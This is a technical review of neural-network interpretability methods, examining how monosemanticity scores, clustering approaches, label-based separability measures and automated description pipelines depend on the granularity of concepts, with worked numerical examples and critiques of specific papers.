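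The last two rows of the table have the same pattern, so precision and recall alone can't distinguish a broad neuron from a mixed one. In our collection of 800 photographs, "beagle" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 for the unit that fires on beagles and huskies, and so does "taxi" for the unit that fires on huskies and taxis. Gurnee and colleagues had the same problem with two-word phrases. Many early-layer neurons distinguished a phrase such as "prime factors" nearly perfectly from other uses of either word, but in a wider range of text they fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Like the neuron for passive verbs, they all had higher recall than precision.

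To tell the two cases apart, someone has to look at the other inputs that activate the neuron and decide whether they belong with the label, and that decision also depends on the concept list. For example, the "by" in "written by" is part of a passive construction but isn't a passive verb. An interpreter whose list includes "passive construction" may see one meaning where one whose list lacks it sees two.

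Precision also depends on which other inputs the researcher includes. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of probing for politicians. If the data contain only people's names, the researcher can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for politics in general. If the data contain politicians' names and random words, a neuron that seems to respond to politicians might respond to people in general.

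A high F1 score, which combines precision and recall, can hide a label that is much too narrow. One neuron predicted the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but most of the other words in the data came from ordinary text. When Gurnee and colleagues counted all the neuron's activations, fewer than half were on paper titles and the rest were on section titles, so "title" would have been a better label.

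Other neurons seemed to respond to the names of particular kinds of athlete, because the researchers had probed with athletes' names. When they averaged each neuron's activation over every token in the model's vocabulary, they found that most of these neurons responded to words about a sport in general. The neuron that had seemed to respond to hockey players' names responded to words about Canada.

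Gurnee and colleagues found their best candidates for monosemantic neurons among those that respond to the language or type of a text. Setting a French neuron to zero in the smallest model increased the model's prediction loss on French text by 8 percent on average and left other languages nearly unaffected. But the neuron also fired on French names in text that wasn't French. Gurnee and colleagues think it is monosemantic, but say that proving this would require deciding what counts as French and then checking billions of tokens for rare exceptions.

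## Do monosemanticity scores measure one meaning or narrowness?

Large networks have too many units to inspect by hand, so several research groups have designed scores that automatically rate how monosemantic a unit is. Some scores measure the similarity of the inputs that activate a unit, some check for separate clusters among those inputs, and others test whether the unit's activation distinguishes inputs with different labels. Each has a setting that determines how broad a single meaning can be. Similarity scores in particular favour narrow units, so a unit with one broad meaning can score lower than a unit that mixes two narrow meanings.

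### Similarity among the active images

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced the MonoSemanticity score for image models. They run $N$ images through a model and rescale a unit's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. A separate network, the image encoder, turns each image into a vector. If $a_n$ is the unit's rescaled activation on image $n$, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors for images $n$ and $m$, then

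$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}$$

Pach and colleagues' monosemanticity score is an average similarity over all pairs of images, in which a pair counts heavily only if both images activate the unit strongly. They use every image because units differ in how specialised they are, so it is hard to choose a number of top images that suits them all. Units that score about 0.9 include some that fire on close-up pictures of koalas.

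An earlier preprint of the paper (2025) gives a formula that instead divides by $N(N-1)$, the number of ordered pairs of images. Under that formula, a unit that fires at full strength on 50 images out of 50,000 could score at most about one in a million, because nearly every pair would contribute zero. Both versions report scores as high as 1.00, so the numbers must come from the published formula. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also gives the published formula when restating the method.

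Pach and colleagues compared the score with human judgement on 1,000 pairs of units. For each unit, people saw a grid of the 16 images that activated it most. The majority of three judges agreed with the score on 82.8 percent of pairs (79.0 percent in the preprint). Agreement was 56.6 percent when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100 percent when they differed by more than 0.8.

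The judges had to choose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". People will usually pick a grid of koalas over a grid of assorted animals, but they needn't think that the unit that responds to assorted animals has two meanings. The study is good evidence that the score tracks how alike a unit's top images look to people, but much weaker evidence about whether people would describe the unit with one concept.

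### How a pure unit can score below a mixture

We can see the problem in the earlier collection of 800 photographs, 100 each of eight kinds of animal and vehicle. Suppose the encoder assigns a similarity of 1 to two photographs of the same kind, 0.5 to two of sibling kinds such as beagles and huskies, 0.2 to a dog and a cat or a car and a boat, and 0 to an animal and a vehicle.

Unit B fires equally on all 400 animals and on nothing else. Each of its photographs forms a pair with 399 others, of which 99 show the same kind, 100 a sibling kind, and 200 the other sort of animal:

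$$\mathrm{MS}_B = \frac{99(1) + 100(0.5) + 200(0.2)}{399} = 0.47$$

Unit C fires on huskies and taxis. Each of its photographs forms a pair with 99 of the same kind and 100 of the other kind:

$$\mathrm{MS}_C = \frac{99(1) + 100(0)}{199} = 0.50$$

The perfect animal detector, B, scores slightly lower than the mixture. This order depends on the similarities we chose. If dogs and cats had a similarity of 0.4, B would score higher than the mixture, at 0.57. But the gap can also be larger. A unit that fires on all 100 huskies and ten taxis scores 0.83, while a unit that fires on exactly the beagles and huskies scores only 0.75.

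Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues found a faster way to calculate the score, and their version helps explain this. If $h_n$ is the encoder's vector for image $n$, scaled to length 1, then

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\left\lVert \sum_n a_n h_n \right\rVert^2 - \sum_n a_n^2}{\left(\sum_n a_n\right)^2 - \sum_n a_n^2}$$

When many images activate the unit, the subtracted terms hardly matter, and the score is close to the squared length of the activation-weighted average of the image vectors. That average is short when the vectors spread widely around one centre, as they might for "animal", but it can be equally short when they form two tight clusters far apart, as they might for huskies and taxis.

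One possible correction is to compare each unit's set of images only with other sets of the same size. In our collection, a random set has an expected score of 0.24. The highest possible score is 0.75 for a set of 200 photographs, which must contain two sibling kinds to reach it, and 0.47 for a set of 400, which must contain all the animals or all the vehicles. We can rescale each set's score so that 0 is the expected score of a random set and 1 is the highest possible for its size.

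| Unit fires on | Score | Score corrected for size |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Beagles and huskies (A) | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| All animals (B) | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Huskies and siamese cats | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Huskies and taxis (C) | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The corrected score no longer penalises A and B for being broad, and the dog-and-cat mixture scores between them and C. The husky unit with ten stray taxis falls to 0.88, below A.

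With real images, we could estimate the highest possible score from the nearest neighbours of one image that activates the unit, taking as many neighbours as there are activating images. This would also avoid comparing a unit for dogs with an unusually uniform category of the same size. The correction would remove the bias towards narrowness, but the score would still depend on a vocabulary because it would depend on which images the encoder represents as similar.

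### What makes the score rise

Pach and colleagues found that SAE latents score higher than the neurons of the model the SAE was trained on. In the last layer of CLIP, an image-and-text model, neurons averaged 0.0135, while latents from the simpler of the two SAE types they tested averaged between 0.12 and 0.19, depending on dictionary size.

The neurons' scores are almost identical, with a standard deviation of only 0.0002. These neurons can have negative activations, so setting the lowest activation to 0 gives an ordinary image a middling weight. The score is then close to the average similarity of the whole collection, which probably explains why the neurons hardly differ. When Pach and colleagues used a smaller CLIP model as the encoder instead of DINOv2, another image network, the same neurons averaged 0.48. A score of 0.5 is therefore high with DINOv2 but close to the neurons' average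 with CLIP, and we can't learn much from either average about whether a neuron's strongest images belong together.

Sparsity also raises the score. The preprint reports a mean score of 0.37 for an SAE that used about one latent per image and 0.07 for an SAE that used about fifty. Both SAEs had 12,288 latents. The less sparse SAE reconstructed the model's activations much better, accounting for 75 percent of their variance compared with 31 percent for the sparser one.

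Narrowness may explain part of this difference. If we run 50,000 images through both SAEs, a latent in the sparser SAE will fire on about four of them on average, and a latent in the other will fire on about 200. Two hundred images that all show dogs will be less alike than four images of one breed. The latents in the less sparse SAE may also mix more concepts, but we can't tell from the mean score whether latents are broader or more mixed.

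If the score measured only how few images activate a latent, the mean score should keep rising as the dictionary grows. The table shows the mean scores for CLIP's last layer when Pach and colleagues increased dictionary size and kept about 20 latents active per image.

| Latents in the SAE | Mean score | Best score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| 3,072 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
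| 12,288 | 0.16 | 0.85 | −0.04 |
| 49,152 | 0.13 | 1.00 | −0.10 |

The mean rises and then falls, so the largest dictionaries must contain many latents that fire on dissimilar images. The score gives those latents low values even when they fire rarely. The rising best score is less informative, because the best of 49,152 latents will tend to score higher than the best of 768 even if the larger set is no better on average. A latent that fires on only two photographs can score 1.00 if they are nearly identical, or get the worst score if they are unrelated.

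Pach and colleagues also tested whether the score follows a taxonomy. They used a Matryoshka SAE, which arranges its latents in nested groups. The first group must reconstruct the activations alone, the first two must do so together, and so on, which encourages the early latents to be broad. They trained it on photographs from iNaturalist, a collection sorted by biological species, and sized the five groups according to the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each latent, they found the lowest common ancestor of every pair among its top 16 images and averaged those ancestors' depths in the taxonomy.

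| Group of latents | Average depth of common ancestor | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.33 | 0.06 |
| Second | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| Third | 3.85 | 0.09 |
| Fourth | 3.86 | 0.16 |
| Fifth | 4.06 | 0.24 |

They conclude that the most specialised latents are in the last group, which treats the score as a measure of specialisation. The same score would be an odd measure of how many meanings a latent has, since it would rate a latent for all plants as less monosemantic than a latent for orchids simply because plants are more varied. Depth is ambiguous in the same way, because the common ancestor is shallow both for a mixture of two distant families and for a single broad category.

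Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained SAEs to increase the monosemanticity score. Their faster formula takes about a second for 65,536 images, compared with 25 minutes for the original, so they could add the score to the training loss. For one SAE trained on CLIP, the mean score rose from 0.36 to 0.51, while the share of variance that the SAE reconstructed hardly changed (0.786 to 0.781).

In one example from Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues, the new loss seems to have made a latent more consistent across activation strengths. Without the loss, the latent's strongest activations were on polar bears and ice, but its weaker ones included sports and food. With it, the latent fired mostly on polar bears and other bears at every strength. They also measured class purity, the share of a latent's active images that come from its most common class, which rose from 0.15 to 0.72 in the best case.

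Class purity favours narrowness too, so it can't show whether the method also discourages good broad latents. With our eight kinds as the classes, purity is 0.25 for the perfect animal unit and 0.5 for the mixture of huskies and taxis. A fairer test would check whether the SAE still has latents that match broad categories such as "animal" after training with the new loss.

A latent that activates narrowly may still have broad effects. Pach and colleagues used an SAE to change what a chatbot wrote about images, and report that forcing a "golden retriever" latent to a high value could produce any dog-related output. They suggest the language model may not distinguish breeds as finely as the SAE does. This latent would score higher than a "dog" latent because it is narrower, although someone steering with them might see no difference.

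### Counting clusters

Another approach is to look for a gap between clumps, such as the one between huskies and taxis. This requires deciding how large a gap must be to separate two meanings.

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, let the user decide how finely to separate concepts. For each neuron they studied in a late layer of an image classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and measured the distances between them in the layer's activations. They then merged the closest images into clusters, and those clusters into larger ones, until the next merge would exceed a cut-off distance.

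At a cut-off of 15, one neuron has a cluster of apples and a cluster of sports scenes. Another has a cluster of general underwater scenes, such as coral, and a cluster of scuba divers. The underwater clusters merge at a cut-off of about 17, but the apples and sports scenes stay apart until about 28. At a cut-off of 20, the underwater neuron has one concept and the first neuron still has two.

O'Mahony and colleagues present the adjustable cut-off as an advantage because it lets users separate concepts as finely as they need to. They also suggest that it may help to think of concepts as varying continuously. In a small study, eight people correctly picked out every image that came from a different cluster. This shows that the clusters are recognisably different, but not that their meanings are unrelated, since most people could also tell beagles from huskies, which are both dogs.

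The distance at which two clusters merge is more informative than the number of clusters, because it shows that apples and sports scenes are further apart than coral and divers. To interpret that distance, we could compare it with the distances between familiar categories in the same layer, such as two breeds of dog, dogs and cats, or dogs and cars. Reporting that a neuron's two clusters are about as far apart as dogs and cats is much more useful than reporting that the neuron has two concepts.

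*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) also describes a clustering method with a cut-off of 0.5, but this method keeps the whole tree of merges so that researchers can see which of a neuron's clusters are closely related. It compares inputs after multiplying each entry of their representation by the neuron's weight for that entry, so differences in entries with small weights count for little.

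Some methods let an algorithm choose the number of clusters. *DUNE* (2026) uses one called HDBSCAN to group a unit's inputs by which units in the previous layer contributed to its activation, but the user still has to set the minimum cluster size. Different groups of contributing units may also represent the same concept. The dog-head neuron that Olah and colleagues found receives input from separate neurons for left-facing and right-facing heads, so DUNE might well assign it two concepts.

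By contrast, the clustering method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* always sorts 1,000 texts from the top 1 percent of a unit's activations into five clusters. A language model describes each cluster, and the unit's score is the average similarity of the five descriptions. The paper defends the fixed number as a balance between detail and readability, and argues that it does no harm to a monosemantic unit because the five descriptions will be similar.

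That works for a unit that fires on one narrow subject. But a unit for animals in general might get separate descriptions for pets, insects, farm animals, fish and birds, which could look like five meanings. To correct for breadth, researchers could run the same procedure on texts about a subject known to be a single broad concept, such as animals, and see how similar the five descriptions are.

PRISM reports a related check in which a unit's real descriptions were notably more similar than descriptions assigned at random. A unit's descriptions therefore have something in common, but they may not amount to a single concept. PRISM also varied the number of clusters. With more clusters, a unit's best description fitted better, but the average description fitted worse because the method split coherent patterns.

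To test a description, the researchers had a language model write ten texts that matched it, then checked whether these activated the unit more than random texts did. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, the best of the five descriptions had an average AUC of 0.85, while all five averaged 0.65. An earlier method that writes only one description scored 0.64. Reporting the best of five therefore makes the method's descriptions look much better than they typically are, and it probably favours whichever narrow pattern the unit responds to most reliably.

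*NeuronScope* (2026) starts from explanations instead of inputs. It breaks a neuron's explanations into small parts and groups them by meaning. This adds another choice about granularity, because the number of groups can depend on how finely the language model divides the explanations.

### Clusters with names

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, required clusters to match nameable concepts as well. For each neuron in the late layers of an image classifier, they took the 50 image patches that activated it most and represented them as vectors with CLIP. They divided the patches into two, three, four or five clusters, whichever gave the cleanest separation. Their Polysemanticity Index multiplies three scores:

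- The first measures how well separated the clusters are.
- The second measures how closely the clusters match the class labels of the images.
- The third measures how clearly each cluster matches one phrase from a list of 1,602, which they made from 200 class names and 67 general concepts.

Each score is adjusted for chance. Every neuron is assigned at least two clusters, so a neuron with one meaning can show up only as a low score.

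The second score depends on the granularity of the labels. It uses normalised mutual information, which is 1 when clusters and labels match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose the top patches of unit A form a beagle cluster and a husky cluster. The score is 1 if the patches are labelled by breed, but 0 if they are all labelled "dog". Since the index multiplies the scores, switching from breed labels to "dog" could turn strong evidence of polysemanticity into weak evidence.

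The third score compares each cluster's best-matching phrase with its second-best. Adding both "beagle" and "dog" to the list would probably reduce the difference for a cluster of beagles, even though the neuron hasn't changed. The formula also doesn't compare phrases across clusters, so two clusters that both clearly match "dog" could get a high score. A better version would measure how different the clusters' best phrases are from one another, for example by the depth of their lowest common ancestor.

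Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that this score depends on the model that matches images with phrases. When they used a different text encoder for 200 neurons, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.21. Their abstract mentions a comparison between class names and the open vocabulary, which would be relevant here, but they don't report its result.

Their adjustment for chance is also doubtful for the first score. They rotate all the vectors together and attribute any clusters that remain to chance. But a rotation leaves every distance between the vectors unchanged, so it can't remove clusters.

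Gupta and Kumar found higher scores in the last group of layers than in the one before it and concluded that polysemanticity increases with depth. The vocabulary could also explain the difference. They describe the earlier neurons as responding to textures and patterns such as fur and stripes, and the later ones as responding to things like dog faces and car wheels. The later clusters are easier to name from a list made up mainly of object classes, which could raise their scores even if the later neurons are no more mixed.

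They also have some causal evidence. For ten high-scoring neurons, they replaced the most activating patch of an image with another patch. Activation rose when the new patch came from the same cluster and fell when it came from a different one. This suggests that the clusters reflect differences that affect the neuron's activation, but a neuron for dogs might also respond differently to patches of beagles and huskies.

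### Scores based on labels

If researchers start with labelled texts, they don't need an encoder or a clustering algorithm. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how well a unit's activation separates the labels in a data set. Suppose there are $k$ labels. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of the unit's activation on inputs with label $i$, let $M$ be the average of these distributions, and let $H$ be entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The separability score is

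$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

The numerator is the information that the activation gives about the label if all labels are equally common, and the denominator is the most it could give. Fereidouni and colleagues set the score to 1 whenever all of a unit's activations belong to a single label. They average the scores over all units in a layer.

We can calculate this for our three units, counting each as either on or off. For example, we can tell from whether unit B fires if a photograph shows an animal or a vehicle, which is one bit of information. With the labels dog, cat, car and boat, identifying the exact label would take two bits, so unit B's score is $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.71.

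| Unit | Eight leaf kinds | Dog, cat, car, boat | Animal, vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (beagle, husky) | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B (all four animals) | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| C (husky, taxi) | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.00 |

The broadest unit scores highest with the finest labels, so this score doesn't simply favour narrow units. As with the IoU, only the broader labels distinguish A from C. With "animal" and "vehicle", A scores 1 because all its activations fall under one label.

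The formula also gives a score of 1 to a unit that fires at four clearly different strengths for dogs, cats, cars and boats. Under most definitions, this unit would be polysemantic. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that a unit active on several concepts may still count as monosemantic if its activations for them are clearly distinct. Their reason is practical. They remove a concept from a model by reducing an activation more when that concept is more likely to have caused it, and this worked better on SAE latents than on the original neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. Separability therefore seems useful for editing a model, even if it is a poor guide to whether a unit has one meaning.

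The average score was 0.37 for neurons in Gemma-2-2B, 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents, and 0.71 for an SAE with about 65,000, using the four topics of a news data set as labels. Larger SAEs scored higher on all five data sets. Narrowness may explain some of these higher scores, because a latent that fires on only one text gets a score of 1, whatever the text is about. Researchers could correct for this by including only latents that fire on a minimum number of texts, and by shuffling the labels to see how high the score goes by chance.

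The choice of labels can change which SAE scores higher. An earlier version of the paper (2025) included two sets of film reviews labelled only as positive or negative. On one set, the larger SAE scored 0.22 and the smaller one 0.39. Fereidouni and colleagues later replaced both sets with data on parts of speech and on types of name. Neither choice of data is wrong. An SAE can separate news topics well and sentiment badly, so one score isn't enough to describe how monosemantic its latents are.

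A list of labels can also leave out the concept a unit responds to. A latent that fires only on the names of months would score close to 0 on the news data if months were equally common in all four topics. Conversely, a latent that fires on tennis scores and horse-racing odds could get a perfect score, because both belong to "sports".

*Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle et al., 2025) introduced another score, the Feature Monosemanticity Score, to measure how far SAEs fall short of isolating single concepts. It also proposes training SAEs with labelled concepts to make particular concepts easier to locate and control. The person who writes the labels then influences both how broad the latents are and how researchers judge them. That is reasonable if a developer knows which concepts a monitor or intervention needs.

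For latents trained without labels, a fairer test would keep the texts the same, label them at several levels, such as "tennis", "sports" and "leisure", and report each unit's score at every level. The score of a broad but coherent unit should rise as the labels get broader, as unit B's does, while the score of a unit that responds to unrelated things should fall.

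## How do interpreters choose how broad a description is?

When a language model describes units in its own words, the concept vocabulary is any description the model can generate. Researchers don't set the granularity directly, but they influence it when they choose the model's examples and instructions, the inputs in the contrast set, and the score that counts as a pass. Granularity also depends on the model's own tendencies in describing units.

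### From examples to a score

Bills and colleagues introduced the standard procedure in 2023, when they had GPT-4 explain neurons in GPT-2. Researchers collect texts that activate a unit, prompt a language model to describe them, and test whether the description lets another model predict the unit's activation on new text (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025).

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for SAE latents. They collected activations over 10 million tokens of text and gave the describer 32-token excerpts, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed. They scored the descriptions in several ways, including:

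- **Simulation:** a model predicts the latent's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
- **Detection:** a model picks out which excerpts activate the latent.
- **Fuzzing:** a model judges whether the marked tokens in an excerpt are the ones that activate the latent.

The choice of excerpts affected how broad the descriptions were. Excerpts with the strongest activations tended to produce concise, specific descriptions that didn't fit weaker activations. Excerpts from the whole activation range produced descriptions that fitted more of the activating text, but some were too broad to be useful. One description begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which covers most nouns. It scored 0.56 on fuzzing, where guessing would score about 0.5.

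### What the describer is told

Paulo and colleagues also told the describer to be concise and not to list possible explanations. If a unit fires on huskies and taxis, a describer that follows these instructions has to find a term that covers both or ignore one.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, were more explicit about what they expected. They had trained a LoRA, a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour, to improve a language model's reasoning. They wanted to interpret the LoRA's 448 activations and the roughly 2,000 latents of an SAE trained on them. For each unit, they gave GPT-5 mini the 64 contexts with the strongest activations and asked for an explanation of at most ten words. Their prompt includes the sentence "Features should have a clear, singular explanation and should be monosemantic", although it also asks the describer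 to note when no such explanation exists. The describer then grades the unit:

| Grade | Wording in the prompt | Do the examples fit the explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "specific, clear, and monosemantic" | All clearly fit |
| 1 | "may be broad or noisy" | All fit |
| 2 | "appears polysemantic" | Some don't clearly fit |

GPT-5 mini put 62 percent of the SAE latents in the first group and 22 percent in the second. Only 22 percent of the LoRA's own activations were in the first group.

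This wording implies that a unit normally has one meaning and that a broader meaning is closer to polysemanticity. A unit that fires on all animals and nothing else could therefore get a worse grade than one that fires only on beagles, though each responds to one concept. The prompt doesn't specify how broad is too broad, so the describer has to decide. If we count the broad but consistent latents as monosemantic, the SAE's share of monosemantic latents rises from 62 to 84 percent.

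The boundary between the second and third grades is also flexible, because the describer grades units against its own explanations. A unit that fires on dogs and cats looks polysemantic if the describer writes "dogs", but not if it writes "pets".

Different describers can also choose different levels of breadth for the same latent. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to describe a latent from its decoder direction alone, without example texts. For one latent, the model wrote "forever", while the automated description on Neuronpedia, a public website, was "lasting, enduring, eternal states". The token with the strongest activation was always "forever", which fits both descriptions. Testing whether the latent also activates on "eternal" and "permanent" would help us choose between them. Meng and colleagues used a language model to filter their training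 descriptions for specificity, among other things, which may have encouraged narrow answers.

### Do describers prefer basic-level names?

People usually call a beagle a dog, and a model trained on what people write may do the same. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, tested this with two open models, Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo. They asked the models to describe the main subject of each of 28,250 photographs "in minimal words", using 50 photographs from each of 565 categories they treated as basic. An answer counted as basic-level if it contained the category's name.

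They also tried a prompt in which the model had to name the relevant kind of expert, say that it was one, and then describe the picture.

| Model | Basic-level answers, ordinary prompt | Basic-level answers, expert prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 60% | 54% |
| Molmo | 52% | 49% |

With the ordinary prompt, both models used basic names more often for living things than for other objects (64 versus 58 percent for Llama, 55 versus 51 percent for Molmo).

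Sawyer and colleagues conclude that the models share the human preference for basic names, and that acting as an expert weakens it, as expertise does in people. The results fit that conclusion but don't establish it. Sawyer and colleagues checked each answer only for the basic name, so the other answers could have been narrower names, broader names, synonyms or mistakes. An answer such as "sports car" would also count as basic if the category was "car". Asking for minimal words favours short, familiar names. Answers were also limited to 30 tokens, and with the expert prompt some of those went on the introduction, which may explain part of the drop in basic names.

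Automated describers may also prefer the basic level when they label units, but these results don't test that directly. The two models named one picture at a time, whereas a describer has to say what many inputs have in common. Both are also much weaker than the models researchers now use as describers. A more direct test would give a describer twenty pictures of huskies and count how often it writes "dog". Until someone does this, a tendency to use basic-level terms is a plausible explanation for labels that are too broad, which is a good reason to check them.

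### The contrast set

Whether a check catches an overly broad label depends on the inactive inputs it uses. Suppose 1 percent of the images in a large collection show dogs, 2 percent show other animals, and the rest show neither. A unit fires on every dog and on nothing else, but a describer calls it "animal". We can score this label by its balanced accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of active images that match the label} + \text{share of inactive images that do not}\right)$$

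All the active images match "animal". If we pick inactive images at random, 97 out of 99 on average show no animal, so the score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{97}{99}\right) \approx 0.99$$

If we use only other animals as the inactive images, every one of them matches the label, and the score falls to $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 0) = 0.5$, no better than guessing.

Now suppose half of the dogs are huskies, and compare three labels for the same unit.

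| Label | Random inactive images | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Husky | 75% | 75% |
| Dog | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 99% | 50% |

With random images, the too-narrow label loses 25 points and the too-broad label loses one point. A researcher who picks descriptions by this score, or trains a model to write descriptions that increase it, will therefore favour broad labels, even though two thirds of the images that match "animal" don't activate the unit.

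The difference between 99 and 100 percent is also hard to detect in a small sample. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts per latent when they compared ways of writing descriptions. In our example, 100 random inactive images would include only two animals on average, and 13 percent of such samples would include none. In those samples, "animal" and "dog" would both score 100 percent. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need better ways to select non-activating examples.

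Interpreters can test whether a description is too broad by using near negatives, which are inactive inputs that resemble the active ones. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) select inactive sentences by their similarity to active ones. They report that existing descriptions of SAE latents tend to be too broad, and that near negatives are better at exposing wrong descriptions.

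### Easy contrasts in tests with people

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in tests with human participants. It compared the neurons of image classifiers with directions from a dictionary learned by a method other than an SAE. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine.

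Colin and colleagues noticed what they call a semantic confound, where people could sometimes use the subject of the images to get the right answer without finding the pattern. In one trial, people only had to realise that the pattern had nothing to do with monkeys. Success in such a trial shows that someone can tell the two sets of images apart, but not that they know what activates the unit.

A second experiment used weakly activating images with the same ImageNet labels as the strongly activating ones. When there weren't enough, it included images from broader categories higher in the WordNet taxonomy. The table shows how often participants chose correctly for the classifier used in both experiments.

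| Weakly activating images | Neurons | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| Original selection | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Matched by category | 76.2% | 85.1% |

The advantage of the dictionary directions grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points, so easy contrasts probably don't explain it. The change within either column is weak evidence on its own, since each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

After reviewing the trials, Colin and colleagues judged that their control had only partly worked. One reason may be that they took the matched images from the 400 that activated each unit least. If a unit fires on all fish, there will be few fish among those 400, and the search will have to use a broader category, such as "animal". The control may therefore be weakest for units that respond to a whole category.

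### Evidence of broad descriptions

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use several scores to find out how a description fails. Three of them concern what activates the unit:

- **Clarity** is high if new texts that a model writes from the description activate the unit more than random texts do.
- **Responsiveness** is high if existing texts that contain the concept activate the unit more than those that don't.
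- **Purity** is high if the unit's strongest activations are all on texts that contain the concept.

One latent responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Clarity was low because texts written from that description didn't reliably activate the latent. Responsiveness and purity were high, presumably because the existing texts included few other uses of "belt". If so, those two scores have the same weakness as a random contrast set.

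Puri and colleagues also studied descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The describer had been trained on descriptions that did well on simulation. The 10 percent of neurons with the best simulation scores had slightly better clarity and responsiveness than average, but worse purity. This fits their view that simulation tends to favour broad descriptions.

With the same describer, average clarity fell from 0.57 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents to 0.46 for one with about 65,000. Puri and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE divides concepts more finely, which makes each latent harder to describe precisely.

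A description can also be true of a latent without distinguishing it from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined labels that experts had written for 722 latents from two language models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1 percent of the latents shared theirs with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 latents. Some of these latents were more specific than the label, according to the experts' notes, which included comments such as "algebra contexts" and "scientific contexts".

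These figures probably overstate how common the problem is in a whole dictionary. McCann notes that many of the latents from one model came from the same conceptual area. More than half of the reused labels also covered latents in different layers. A model may well represent a concept such as plural nouns in several layers, so the shared label could be right for all of those latents. McCann accepts that some of the repetition may come from the model itself rather than from poor labelling.

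McCann proposes testing whether a description distinguishes a latent from similar ones. Suppose one latent fires on dogs and another on cats. A judge gets the description of the dog latent, a text that activates only that latent, and a text that activates only the cat latent. The judge can tell which text fits if the description is "dog", but can only guess if it is "animal", which would therefore score about 0.5. McCann hasn't yet applied this test to a large set of descriptions. The test also doesn't cover nested latents, because any text that activates a dog latent also activates a latent that fires on all animals.

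### Setting the pass mark

A researcher who sorts units into interpretable and uninterpretable ones also has to choose a passing score. In our example, "animal" passes at 0.95 when the contrast set is random images but fails when it is other animals, so the passing score means little unless the researcher also reports the contrast set.

A high average score may not mean much either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports automated interpretability scores of 0.90 for trained SAEs and 0.87 for random baselines, so a pass mark of 0.8 would hardly distinguish them. The trained SAEs' scores are therefore weak evidence that training found meaningful units, though the descriptions of their latents may still be correct.

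The activation level that counts as a success also affects how well a broad description scores. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has a model write sentences from a description and counts those that activate the latent at more than half of its highest recorded level. For the earlier unit, which activates at 1.0 on dogs, 0.6 on wolves and 0.4 on foxes, a wolf would be a success and a fox a failure. The label "canine" would therefore lose points on foxes that it would keep with a threshold of 0.35.

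### Testing and rewriting descriptions

Han and colleagues also use test sentences to improve descriptions. In SAGE, language models propose several explanations from a latent's ten strongest examples and write sentences to test each one. They then use the resulting activations to accept, reject or rewrite the explanation, and repeat the process if necessary.

Neuronpedia described one latent as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested the latent on "won't" and "don't", which didn't activate it, and narrowed the description to "can't". Another latent responded to locks in computer code, which stop two parts of a program from using the same data at once. A sentence about turning the lock on a door didn't activate it. A model wrote these sentences as near negatives to test a particular explanation.

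The models also had instructions to be specific, for example to prefer "English -tion suffixes" over "English words". This should make broad descriptions less common, but it could also make descriptions too narrow for units that really are broad.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia on 12 layers from three language models, with ten latents per layer. Sentences written from the descriptions had an average success rate of 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia. The correlation between predicted and actual activations on held-out text averaged 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia.

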